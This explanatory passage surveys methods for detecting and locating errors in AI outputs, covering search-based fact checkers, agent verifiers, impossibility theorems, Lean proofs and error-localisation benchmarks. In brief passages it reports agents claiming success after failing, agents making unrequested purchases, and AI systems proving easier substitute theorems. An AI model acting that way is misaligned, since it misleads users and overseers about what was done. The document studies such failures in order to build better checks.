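Retrieved evidence can expose a confident error because it does not depend on how sure the model was. To get labels for their probes, Obeso and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each entity in a text and mark it as supported, not supported, or lacking enough information. To test this checker, they planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. It caught 729 of them (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

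Even a web search with a capable model missed one planted error in five. A search may return nothing useful, and the model that reads the results can misjudge them. The probes' AUROC of 0.90 measures agreement with this checker's labels, which are often wrong. A person who independently labelled 50 entities agreed with the checker on 84% of them.

Evidence can also come from the system's own records. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, built a checker for *agents*, language models that carry out tasks such as booking a table by clicking and typing on websites. Such an agent may report success when it has failed. The checker, called the Universal Verifier, works in these steps:

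- It writes a list of criteria from the task alone, before it receives any record of what the agent did.
- It scores every screenshot for relevance to each criterion and keeps the most relevant ones for that criterion.
- It judges each criterion from these screenshots, which take precedence over the agent's own account.
- It looks separately for harmful actions that nobody requested, such as buying a warranty along with the product.

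Rosset and colleagues compared the Universal Verifier's verdicts with human ones. Their "false positives" are missed failures, meaning runs that a verifier passed but people judged to have failed. One older verifier missed at least 45% of the failures and another missed at least 22%, while the Universal Verifier missed between 1% and 8%. They attribute the improvement to the combined effect of their design choices, but the Universal Verifier also used a different model, GPT-5.2, while the older ones used GPT-4o and o4-mini.

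A record of this kind can refute the claim that the agent booked a table for Friday, since the confirmation page shows the date. It provides little evidence about whether the restaurant's food is good. A checker can detect errors in matters the evidence covers, but has the same problem as before with other claims.

### Learning from true statements alone

HALT and the probes both learned from examples that people or other models had labelled as right or wrong. Labels for errors are expensive, while true text is plentiful, so it would be convenient if a detector could learn from true statements alone. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, prove that for most sets of possibilities it cannot. Their theorem rests on an idealised setting:

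- There is a numbered list, possibly infinite, of candidate worlds. Each world is the set of statements that are true in it, and the theory calls such a set a *language*.
- One of these worlds, *K*, is the actual one, but the detector does not know which.
- The detector receives the true statements of *K* one at a time, in any order. Every true statement appears eventually, and no false one ever does.
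- *G* is the set of everything that the model can output. The detector can ask whether a given statement belongs to *G* or to any candidate world.
- After each new example the detector guesses whether *G* contains anything false. It succeeds if, from some point on, all its guesses are right.

Most of these conditions make detection easier. The data contain no mistakes, and there is no limit on computing power or on the time before the guesses become right. Even so, by the theorem, a detector exists for a list of worlds if and only if some program can *identify* the actual world from the same examples, meaning that it eventually names *K* and never changes its answer again.

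As *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) recounts, E. Mark Gold studied identification in 1967 as a model of how a child learns a language from correct sentences without being told which sentences are wrong, and his results were largely negative. In 1980, Dana Angluin found the exact condition under which identification is possible. Each candidate language must have a finite *tell-tale* set of sentences that no smaller candidate within that language fully contains, and the program must be able to find these sets. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) notes that even the collection of all regular languages, which are among the simplest that computer scientists study, fails this condition.

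Identification is enough for detection because the detector can run the identifying program, which eventually settles on *K*, and compare the model's outputs with the program's current guess. If *G* contains a falsehood, the detector reaches it after finitely many steps.

The proof in the other direction explains why true examples are not enough. They rule out any candidate world that lacks one of them, but they never rule out a larger world that contains all of *K* and some falsehoods as well. A hallucination detector can rule out those larger worlds. The proof treats each candidate world as a model's output and uses the detector to check it for falsehoods. The detector eventually flags the worlds that are too large, so the first candidate on the list that fits the examples and isn't flagged is *K*. Anyone with a detector could therefore identify the world, so detection is impossible wherever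 identification is impossible.

A made-up court shows the difficulty. Its cases are numbered from 1, either up to some last case or without end, and a model can cite any number. An opponent shows the detector case 1 repeatedly. At some point the detector has to report that the model hallucinates, because case 1 may be the only real one. The opponent then shows case 2 until the detector reports hallucination again, then moves on to case 3, and continues through the numbers. Every number eventually appears, so all the citations were real, yet the detector has wrongly reported hallucination infinitely often.

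Some infinite lists do allow detection. If each candidate world consists of the multiples of one number, the greatest common divisor of the examples eventually equals that number and identifies the world. (Karbasi and colleagues cite this collection as one that defeats every detector. That appears to be a slip, but it does not affect the theorem.)

Labelled errors make detection possible for every list of worlds. In the second theorem, the detector receives every possible statement, true or false, with a correct label. It classifies the model as sound until it receives a statement labelled "false" that the model can produce. If *G* contains a falsehood, such a statement eventually appears. Karbasi and colleagues take this as support for training detectors on errors that experts have marked. The proof shows less than that, because its detector only looks up labels and does not learn to recognise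 new errors. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a real detector needs.

The first theorem also does not rule out checking individual claims, because it concerns everything a model could output, which in the court example is an infinite set. A single claim can be checked even with true examples alone, by calling it false until it appears among them. This rule eventually gives the right answer, but it wrongly flags every true claim that has not appeared yet, and nobody can tell how long to wait.

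In the same setting, Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed in 2024 that a program can always learn to generate new true statements. It can keep to a safe subset of them, whereas a detector has to judge whatever the model outputs. Checking is therefore harder than generating here, unlike in the invoice example, where adding up two items was easier than reading the page.

### Invented entities

An invented entity is a practical example of the too-large world problem. If a model makes up a customer called Marta Lindqvist, no true record in the company's database contradicts her existence.

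Whether the database can detect that Lindqvist is an error depends on its rules. *Constraints* are conditions the database software enforces on every entry, and *The Third Restructuring of Software Form* lists several kinds. A uniqueness constraint forbids two customers from having the same number, and a foreign-key constraint requires every order to refer to a customer already in the customer table. If the model enters an order for Lindqvist, who is not in the table, the foreign-key constraint blocks it. If the model first adds her as a new customer with an unused number, both constraints are met and the order goes through.

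The foreign key works because the company treats its customer table as complete, so absence from the table counts as evidence of an error. Absence from the open web is weaker evidence, because many real people don't appear there. Obeso and colleagues label an entity as hallucinated even when the search found too little information to decide. This catches invented entities but also flags some obscure real people and publications.

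### True facts in a false combination

Checkers for long texts often split an answer into single claims and test each against a source, which can miss errors in how the claims fit together. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives an example about a couple, Amy and Mike. In the true account, Mike is violent, Amy leaves him, and she later goes out with John. A rearranged version keeps the same events but puts the outing first, which falsely implies that it provoked the violence.

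To test checkers on such cases, they took 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes and had a language model break each into a sequence of events. They shuffled the events to different degrees and had the model write the new sequence as a smooth narrative. The checkers then had to score the true summaries higher than the rearranged ones.

FactScore, which tests facts one by one, got an AUROC of 0.50, which is no better than chance. GPT-4o mini, the same model FactScore used, reached 0.64 when it compared the whole summary with the source, the best result of any existing checker in the test. Newer models may do better at this comparison, but a method that judges each fact separately cannot check the order of events, even though the source contains it. When Zheng and colleagues had their own checker verify the order of events as well, it outperformed the existing claim-by-claim methods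 by more than 8%.

### Omissions

An omission leaves no false statement for a checker to flag. A summary of TechCorp's results might report the revenue of $2.1 billion but leave out that analysts had expected more, and every claim in it would pass. To detect the omission, a checker needs a reference for what the answer should contain. On the invoice, the total serves as that reference, because the remaining items no longer add up to it if the model skips one.

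For open tasks, someone has to write the list of criteria. Rosset and colleagues have their verifier write the criteria before it receives the agent's record, because they found that a model that writes and scores criteria in one step tailors them to what the agent did. Such a model may leave out a criterion for a step that the agent skipped. Even with a good list, whether something is missing can depend on what the user wanted. Rosset and colleagues ask whether an answer about where the 2025 NeurIPS conference takes place may leave out its secondary venue in Mexico City, and people could reasonably disagree.

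### A source that is wrong

If an article misstates a company's revenue and the model repeats the figure, checking the model's output against the article will not detect the error. Detecting it requires another source that did not copy its figure from the article, such as the company's accounts.

A wrong reference can also make correct outputs look wrong. Rosset and colleagues found that language models often write "phantom criteria", requirements that the task never stated, and the checker then marks down agents that did what the user asked. In the second theorem by Karbasi and colleagues, if someone labels even one true statement as false and the model can produce it, the detector reports that the model hallucinates and never reverses that result.

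Karbasi and colleagues assume clean data and leave detection with faulty labels as an open problem. *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (2025) reviews work on faulty data for the related task of identification. One approach allows infinitely many false examples but controls how densely they occur. Another requires each corrupted example to lie within a fixed distance of a true one. Both depend on knowing something about how the source goes wrong, which users of a database or news archive may not know.

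### When errors are rare

A checker's precision falls as the generator improves, as the invoice example showed, and at the error rates of recent models most flags can be false alarms. Suppose a system makes 10,000 claims and 1% of them are wrong, which is close to the per-claim rates OpenAI reported for gpt-5-thinking. The checker catches 90% of the wrong claims and wrongly flags 5% of the right ones.

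| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 wrong claims | 90 | 10 |
| 9,900 right claims | 495 | 9,405 |

Ten errors escape, so the escape rate is 0.1%, a tenth of the original error rate. But only 90 of the checker's 585 flags, about 15%, are errors, so a reviewer has to clear more than five correct claims for every error found.

The same numbers give worse results for whole answers. If each answer contains 50 claims and the results for different claims are independent, about 5% of answers still contain an error that the checker passed. About 92% of error-free answers get at least one flag, so a system that withheld every flagged answer would withhold nearly all answers.

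Tests of detectors seldom reveal this problem, because they usually contain far more errors than a good model makes. In the test by Shapiro and colleagues, about 30% to 95% of responses contained hallucinations, depending on the kind of task. If half of the 10,000 claims were wrong, the checker in the example would raise 4,500 correct flags and 250 false ones, a precision of 95%.

The better probe by Obeso and colleagues has a recall of 72% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. It would flag 72 of the 100 wrong claims and 990 right ones, so only about 7% of the claims it flagged would be wrong.

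Raising recall improves precision only slightly. If the checker in the example caught all 100 errors, only 17% of its flags would mark real errors, because the 495 false alarms would remain. At 90% recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9% for half of the flags to mark real errors.

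## Exact checks and what they leave unchecked

When errors are rare, false alarms pile up for reviewers. A checker that raised none would spare them this work, and one that missed no errors would bring the escape rate to zero. Programmers can build checkers with one or both of these properties for some rules, but the rule may differ from what the user needs.

### Soundness and completeness

A sound checker never passes an output that breaks its rule, so it misses no errors if only such breaches count as errors. A *complete* checker passes every output that obeys the rule, so it raises no false alarms. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a program that rejects everything is sound and one that passes everything is complete. The sum check on the invoice is both sound and complete.

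For some rules, no checker can be both sound and complete. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. A checker could give up completeness and certify only programs without loops or other repetition. It would never certify a program that runs forever, but it would reject every program with a loop, even one that stops after ten rounds.

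Let *R* be the rule that a sound checker tests and *U* what the user needs to be true. Everything that passes satisfies *R*, so an error can escape only if the output satisfies *R* and violates *U*:

escape rate ≤ P(*R* holds and *U* fails)

If the checker is also complete, the two sides are equal. The right-hand side measures the specification gap, and testing *R* more thoroughly does not reduce it.

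### Citations that exist

A program can check a citation by looking up the cited case or paper in a register. If the register contains only real works, and the program requires the title, authors, journal and year to match a single entry, it never passes an invented reference. Matching each part separately isn't enough. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes an editorial in an education journal in which at least nine of the 31 references were to non-existent articles or had wrong journals or authors. Some credited real scholars with articles they never wrote, so a search for the author's name alone would have found a match.

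Strict matching also flags real papers whose titles someone has abbreviated. When Maxim Topaz and colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers, they used AI to separate fabricated references from differences in formatting. This looser matching reduces false alarms, but it is no longer an exact check. According to Retraction Watch, they found that about one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that does not exist, and reviewers had missed these citations.

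The specification gap here is that a cited work can exist without supporting the claim. In a recent case involving a human author, New York University Press withdrew C. W. Howell's history of intelligent design after he attributed a false quotation to the biochemist Michael Behe. Retraction Watch's *University press removes book about intelligent design for misquoting ID proponent* reports that Howell had misread a passage in a court ruling as Behe's own words. The ruling is real, so a register would have confirmed it, and a search of its text would probably have found the passage. To catch the error, someone had to read the passage and work out whose words it contained.

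### Company rules translated into logic

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a product called Automated Reasoning checks that tests a model's answers against a customer's own rules. When AWS introduced it, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024) promised "sound mathematical techniques" for verifying that answers comply with these rules. The process has several steps:

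- The customer supplies a document in ordinary language, such as a staff handbook.
- The software extracts a *policy* from it, which is a set of rules in formal logic.
- The customer tests the policy with sample questions and answers and corrects it.
- When a model answers a user's question, the system expresses the answer in the policy's terms and uses logic to determine whether it agrees with the rules.

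The logic in the last step can be exact even when the translations before it are not. Suppose a handbook grants parental leave to anyone with at least 12 months of service, but the translated rule makes an employee eligible exactly when months > 12, instead of months ≥ 12. A chatbot then tells an employee with exactly 12 months that she isn't eligible. The checker can prove this from the mistranslated rule, so it certifies the false answer (a miss) and would reject the true one (a false alarm), even though every step of its logic is valid.

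Testing the policy helps because a sample question about someone with exactly 12 months would expose the mistake. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) announced a tool that generates such questions. Some wording, such as "reasonable notice", has no precise translation. An Amazon post, reproduced in HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Build verifiable explainability into financial services workflows* (2025), says that automated reasoning cannot handle ambiguous situations and does not suit subjective decisions.

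AWS advertises "up to 99%" for the product. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) defines this as "accuracy at detecting correct responses", while its *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) gives only "up to 99% accuracy". The figure is AWS's own, and "up to" makes it a best result. The number of undetected errors it implies depends on how one reads it. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 900 right and 100 wrong.

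| If 99% is the share of … | Then the checker … |
|---|---|
| right answers that it approves | approves 891 of the 900 right answers and any number of the 100 wrong ones |
| approved answers that are right | lets 9 errors through if it approves 900 answers |
| all its verdicts that are correct | gives 10 wrong verdicts, which could all be approvals of wrong answers |

The longer wording fits the first row best. On that reading, a program that approved everything would score 100%, so the figure alone doesn't measure how many hallucinations the product stops. The figure doesn't guarantee zero hallucinations on any of the three readings. The missing 1% presumably comes mostly from translation, since valid logic does not turn true statements into false ones.

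### A correct solution to the wrong problem

Companies use optimisation to plan deliveries, schedule staff and allocate money. Someone describes the problem in words, an expert turns the description into a mathematical model, and a program called a solver finds the best solution to that model. Language models can now write both the mathematical model and the solver code, but the mathematical model may not match the description, in which case even a perfectly reliable solver would solve the wrong problem.

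Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OptArgus*, give the example of a rule that says "exactly two" in the description and "at most two" in the model. The consequences are easy to follow in a made-up case. A firm must run exactly two of three projects, which would earn 50, 30 and 20. Each variable *x* is 1 if the firm runs the project and 0 if it does not, so the right model is:

maximise 50*x*₁ + 30*x*₂ + 20*x*₃, subject to *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ = 2

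The best solution runs the first two projects and earns 80. If a language model writes ≤ 2 instead of = 2, the solver returns the same solution, so comparing the results doesn't reveal the error. The next year, the projects would earn 50, −10 and −20. The solver would still choose the first two projects under the correct constraint, earning 40, but under the mistranslated one it would choose only the first, earning 50, which looks better but breaks the rule that exactly two projects must run.

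Researchers usually judge these systems by whether the solver reaches the known best value. To find out how much this test misses, Li and colleagues had experts in operations research, the field that studies such problems, label 6,292 outputs from language models. The experts accepted equivalent formulations as correct. For the language model with the highest rate, 31.1% of the outputs that reached the right value misrepresented the problem, counting mistakes in both the mathematical model and the code. This is direct evidence that automatic translation often changes the meaning of a problem in a way that the usual test cannot detect.

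They also built a detector, OptArgus, which compares the description, the mathematical model and the code. Separate language-model agents examine the goal, the variables, the constraints and the implementation, using a catalogue of 83 types of error. On 484 correct examples, OptArgus raised fewer false alarms than a single agent doing the whole job, and it was better at detecting errors that language models had made on their own. But it can still make mistakes. The solver's exactness does not extend to the comparison with the description, where these errors arise.

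### Proofs that a computer can check

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write definitions, theorems and proofs. A small program at its core, the *kernel*, checks that every step of a proof follows from fixed logical rules. Unless the kernel has a bug, a formal theorem whose proof passes this check follows from Lean's axioms. The user also has to check that the proof adds no axioms, since an added axiom could assume the result, and that it doesn't contain "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing step.

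The specification gap is that the formal theorem may not be the intended one. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so the kernel accepts a proof that 3 − 5 = 0. The proof is correct under Lean's definition but would mislead a reader who expects ordinary arithmetic. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2022), users complained that formal versions of some Mathematical Olympiad problems were weaker than the originals, so a system could "solve" a problem by proving something easier. More recently, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* presents 68 problems and warns that the 18 formal statements written by AI may contain errors.

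One precaution is to settle the theorem before the proof is written. *Updates* (GasStationManager, 2026) recommends keeping the theorem statements in separate files and using other programs to confirm that the finished proof establishes them. This stops an AI system from swapping the theorem for an easier one. A person still has to read the statements and judge whether they are right.

Even when the formal theorem is right, the Lean proof may not verify the written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, tested this with the small theorem that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. They wrote a deliberately wrong proof that factorises the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0 this gives −1, but the original expression gives 1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to write the argument in Lean, it used the correct factorisation,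 (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), so the Lean proof passed even though the written proof was still wrong.

They found similar differences in a much larger proof. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and published a written proof along with a Lean version. One estimate in the written proof needs *m* + 4 derivatives of a function to control *m* derivatives of the result, while the closest Lean theorem needs *m* + 5, so the Lean theorem is weaker. Another estimate differs from its Lean counterpart in both content and derivation.

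Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen believes that the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The mismatch arises because a system that translates a written proof keeps revising its Lean version until the kernel accepts it, and the kernel accepts any valid proof of the theorem. If the written argument has a gap, the easiest way to get a proof accepted is to find a different argument.

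### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model produced them during an evaluation in which it attempted about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Only some have formal proofs in Lean. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third of the results, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gives the repository's figure as about 42% of the main results. The sources may be counting different things, and OpenAI had promised to add more formal proofs after the release.

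OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that some results without formal proofs could contain errors. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day. One had a sign error that invalidated an argument, and the other two depended on a construction from that manuscript. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting statements. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found the errors in an internal audit, but Infobae says outside experts spotted the error behind the withdrawals.

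Outside checking has covered little of the collection so far. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) says he found seven of them relevant and only one verified in Lean. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most results to be right or repairable, but he also expects errors, some possibly serious. He is mainly concerned about the proofs not verified in Lean. The three withdrawals therefore give only a lower limit on the number of seriously flawed manuscripts.

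The formalised results in the collection include a Lean-certified proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known problem in theoretical computer science. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote the day after the release that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far. If the formal statement is right, mathematicians can rely on the certificate that the conjecture is true, but they won't know why it is true until someone understands the argument.

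The kernel also can't check claims about novelty, so the announcement of a result can be wrong even when its Lean proof is correct. OpenAI published ten other results in August 2026 and said in its press release that the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Scientific American reported that, according to experts, two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

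### How far the zero extends

Exact checks achieve zero errors on the rule they test. This is useful because a sound checker doesn't miss violations when the output is long or convincing. The remaining errors are in the translation and in whatever the rule leaves out, so the check's value depends on whether people can inspect the rule more easily than the output.

For some theorems, a person can check that the formal statement is faithful. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took AI agents 11 days and ran to some 13 million lines. Nobody could read all of it, but the theorem fits in one sentence: no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. A mathematician can check the formal version of that sentence and the definitions it uses, and leave the rest to Lean's kernel. A textbook is harder to check because it contains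 many definitions and theorems, and each needs a faithful translation. Quanta Magazine says that a Meta paper from May 2026, which claimed to have formalised 26 textbooks, contained many errors. It also reports that experts accepted Anthropic's proof and several later formalisations by the start-up Axiom Math, including a large textbook, so AI translation appears to have improved within a few months.

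Bastounis and colleagues argue that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that doing so is harder than Turing's problem of deciding whether a program stops. Like the inevitability theorems for language models, this is a worst-case result, so it does not show how often real translations fail.

A company's rules are harder to inspect than a single theorem, because the formal policy may be nearly as long as the handbook and few employees can read logic. Errors in the policy are also more consistent than a language model's own errors. A model may give one employee the wrong answer about parental leave and the next employee the right one. With the mistranslated rule, the checker approves the wrong answer for every employee with exactly 12 months of service until someone corrects the symbol. After that, the error can recur only if the system mistranslates an individual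 answer into the policy's terms.

A certificate is of little use to outsiders who cannot read the rule it was checked against. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework underlying much of particle physics, and that it had completed a Lean version. It did not release the 1,147-page proof. The blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop* complained that the press release did not specify what "existence" meant. The kernel may well have accepted a valid proof, but physicists could not tell from the announcement which theorem it proves.

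## Finding where the error is

When a checker rejects an answer, someone still has to find out what is wrong with it. On the invoice there were only three figures to suspect, but a long answer offers many more, and "where" can mean several things. Suppose a chain of language models writes a report on TechCorp, the company from the earlier example, whose revenue of $2.1 billion fell short of the expected $2.3 billion. The source article also contains a forecast of $2.4 billion for the next quarter. The first model has the instruction to extract "the revenue", and it picks the forecast. The second model compares this with the expected figure and gets a surplus of $0.1 billion. The third writes that TechCorp exceeded expectations. There are now four possible answers to the question of where the error is:

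- The wrong phrase is "exceeded".
- The wrong claim is that revenue was higher than analysts had expected.
- The first wrong step is the extraction of $2.4 billion.
- The cause in the system is the instruction, which doesn't specify a quarter.

The repair depends on where the error is. Replacing "exceeded" with "fell short of" corrects one sentence. Correcting the extracted figure also corrects anything else later models computed from it. Rewriting the instruction prevents the same mistake in the next report.

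### Wrong phrases

Claim-by-claim checkers such as FactScore locate wrong claims automatically, but finding the exact words is harder. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, test this with HaluCheck, a collection of almost 43,000 pairs of texts in English and Chinese. One text in each pair is correct and the other contains errors. Natural errors are fairly rare and expensive to label, so Qiu and colleagues planted theirs:

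- They started from Wikipedia passages and from questions with known answers.
- Software picked out the names, dates and numbers in the passages, and a language model changed some of them. It credited facts to the wrong person, shifted numbers, or added invented details.
- Three models from different families shared this work. A text stayed in the collection only if all three rated it highly enough.
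- The system recorded every change, which gives the exact position of each error and the right content.

In one example, the planted changes turn an Israeli music duo formed in 2010 and based in Tel Aviv into a Norwegian duo formed in 1985 and based in Reykjavik. Other changes are as small as changing a song's date from 1941 to 1942. People inspected samples of the texts and confirmed about 98% of the planted changes in them.

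In the test, fourteen models had to judge whether a passage contained a hallucination, and could answer "uncertain". If a model answered yes, it also had to quote the wrong words and correct them. *Accuracy* gives one point for a right verdict and half a point for "uncertain". Half the passages contain errors, so guessing scores about 50%. *Span F1* combines precision and recall for the quoted phrases. The *correction rate* is the share of correctly located errors for which the model also supplied the right content. The table shows five of the models on English text.

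| Model | Accuracy | Span F1 | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.87% | 72.95 | 86.00% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.53% | 60.12 | 72.93% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.10% | 46.99 | 64.57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.33% | 42.88 | 63.83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.80% | 23.65 | 21.12% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's correction rate of 86% covers only the errors it located. If the precision and recall behind its span F1 are about equal, the model located 73 of every 100 planted errors and corrected 63. It failed to locate 27 and located another 10 without correcting them. By the same estimate, GPT-5.4 located 43 and corrected 27, so it failed to locate 57 and left 16 of the located errors uncorrected. Both models failed more often at location than at correction, but some of the location failures began as detection failures, because when a model judges a faulty passage correct, every error in it counts as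 not located.

The half point for "uncertain" also affects the ranking. GPT-5 Mini gave that reply for 56% of the English passages, and its accuracy was 65%, below GPT-5.4's. But when it gave a verdict, it was right about 84% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-5.4. In a separate set of descriptions of invented entities, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered "uncertain" for 93% of the English ones and flagged the other 7%. The set contains no real entities, so it does not show how often the model would give either answer for those.

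Planted errors may differ from the ones that models make on their own, so Qiu and colleagues also tested the 14 models on natural errors from other collections. In English, accuracy on planted and natural errors had a correlation of 0.95, so the models probably rank similarly on both, even if their exact accuracy differs.

The correction rates are less certain. A language model decided whether each quoted phrase and correction matched the planted error. When Qiu and colleagues replaced it with a program that compares characters, the average correction rate rose from 47% to 63%. The two sets of correction rates had a correlation of only 0.65, compared with 0.97 for span F1.

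Web search helped five Qwen3 models detect, locate and correct errors, and generally helped more than longer reasoning did. Training two of them on HaluCheck examples raised their scores on the HaluCheck test but made them worse on English text and agent tasks from other collections. They may have learned to recognise planted errors rather than to check facts.

### The first wrong step

In a chain of reasoning, an error may become visible only after several further steps. Suppose a company has 40 employees, three eighths of them are engineers, and a third of the engineers work from home. A model works out how many engineers work from home:

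1. Of the 40 employees, 25 are engineers.
2. A third of the engineers work from home.
3. So 25/3, or about 8.3, engineers work from home.

The result in step 3 is absurd, but the division is right. The mistake is in step 1, where the model gave the number of employees who are not engineers. There are 15 engineers, and 5 of them work from home. Someone who repairs only the visible problem might round 8.3 to 8, which removes the one sign of a mistake and leaves the answer wrong.

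Many checkers read a chain from the beginning and blame the first step that the earlier ones do not support. If such a checker accepts step 1 because 25 out of 40 looks plausible, it will blame step 3. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, propose a procedure called PRO (Progression-aware Reasoning Origin) that also looks at what follows each step. It uses an existing language model, without further training, as follows:

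- For each step, the model judges whether the problem and the earlier steps support it, and whether it provides a valid basis for the next step.
- If a step passes the first of these tests but fails the second, the model breaks it and the next step into smaller pieces and checks again.
- Once a failure remains, the model lists up to five steps where the error could have started, including the step where the failure appeared.
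- It rewrites each of these steps and tests whether the new version fits the text before and after it.
- It uses the results to choose the most likely origin.

In the example, rewriting step 1 gives 15 engineers, which fits the problem. Rewriting step 3 achieves nothing, because its division is already right.

Wang and colleagues also prove that checking whether earlier steps support a step does not give enough information. Two chains can pass every such check and still differ in whether one of their steps supports the next. The proof concerns where a problem can first become detectable, so it does not guarantee that PRO finds where the problem began.

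In one medical case, a model had to explain what damages the insulin-producing cells of a 10-year-old boy with newly diagnosed diabetes. Step 2 asserted a cause without support. Steps 3 and 4 correctly described inherited risk and the immune cells involved, so nothing looked wrong until step 5. That step mentioned "furosemide-producing beta cells", but beta cells produce insulin, and furosemide is a drug. GoV, an existing method that checks reasoning from the first step onward, placed the error at step 5, while PRO correctly placed it at step 2.

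The case comes from a test with 450 chains of medical reasoning, half of which contained an error planted at a known step.

| Model | First errors found, GoV | First errors found, PRO | Correct chains passed, GoV | Correct chains passed, PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 28% | 40% | 82% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 29% | 38% | 80% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 34% | 42% | 59% | 49% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12% | 27% | 88% | 87% |

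PRO found more of the first errors with every model, but always fewer than half. It also rejected more of the correct chains. PRO wasn't always the best method. DeepSeek-V3.2 found 45% of the first errors when it judged each chain as a whole, although it accepted only a third of the correct chains.

On 400 solutions to school mathematics problems, PRO's lead over GoV was smaller, at most six percentage points, and it had no lead with Qwen2.5-32B. Looking at later steps also helps little without the final tracing stage, which compares possible origins of the error. When Wang and colleagues removed that stage, the share of first errors found with Qwen2.5-32B fell from 68% to 45%.

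PRO's advantage over GoV grows with the length of the chain. On an arithmetic task with variable depth, both scored about 99% at the shallowest setting, but at the deepest, GoV fell to 47% and PRO to 57%.

### Long runs by agents

An agent's run can contain dozens of searches, calculations and clicks, and several agents may share the work. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) calls a wrong step decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps accordingly, would turn the failure into a success. The step to blame is the earliest decisive one.

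*AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same definition, but lets the run continue from the corrected step without assuming that the rest goes well. If a run contains two independent mistakes, it may still fail after the first is corrected, in which case no single step is responsible under this definition. In practice, the annotators traced each error back to its earliest cause.

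Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents. Three experts spent about 84 hours finding the decisive steps, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own verdicts. When GPT-4o attempted the same task with the whole log at once, it named the right agent in 53.5% of cases. It was better at finding the exact step when it read the log one step at a time, but it still found it in only 14.2% of cases, compared with about 11.6% for choosing steps at random. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, its success rate was close to zero.

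AgentHallu contains 693 shorter runs, with an average of 7.6 steps, and 443 of them contain natural hallucinations. Liu and colleagues tested how well 13 models could find the step responsible for a hallucination. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with a single reading of the whole run, finding 41.1% of the responsible steps, compared with 8.7% for random choice. GPT-5 found 32.7% this way and 42.7% when it read one step at a time, which took more than three times as many tokens.

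Mistakes in using tools were the hardest to locate. The five proprietary models located an average of 11.6% of these, and the best, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, located 19.4%. A wrong argument in a command can look normal to a checker that doesn't track what earlier commands have done.

Scores on AgentHallu may be lower than they would be in everyday use, for two reasons. First, Liu and colleagues removed the easy cases by excluding every run on which four language models agreed completely about the verdict and the responsible step. Second, the right answer is sometimes debatable. Before discussing their verdicts, the human annotators agreed 98.9% of the time on whether a run contained a hallucination, but only 77.9% on which step was responsible.

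HaluCheck also includes agent runs, with newer models as checkers. Qiu and colleagues made these by changing one turn of a real run and adjusting the later turns to match. In one altered run, a database returned 5 and the agent reported 8. On the English runs, GPT-5.4 had the highest detection accuracy, at 72.36%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored almost the same. On the Chinese runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 64.55%, but the other 13 models scored between 45.55% and 54.90%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

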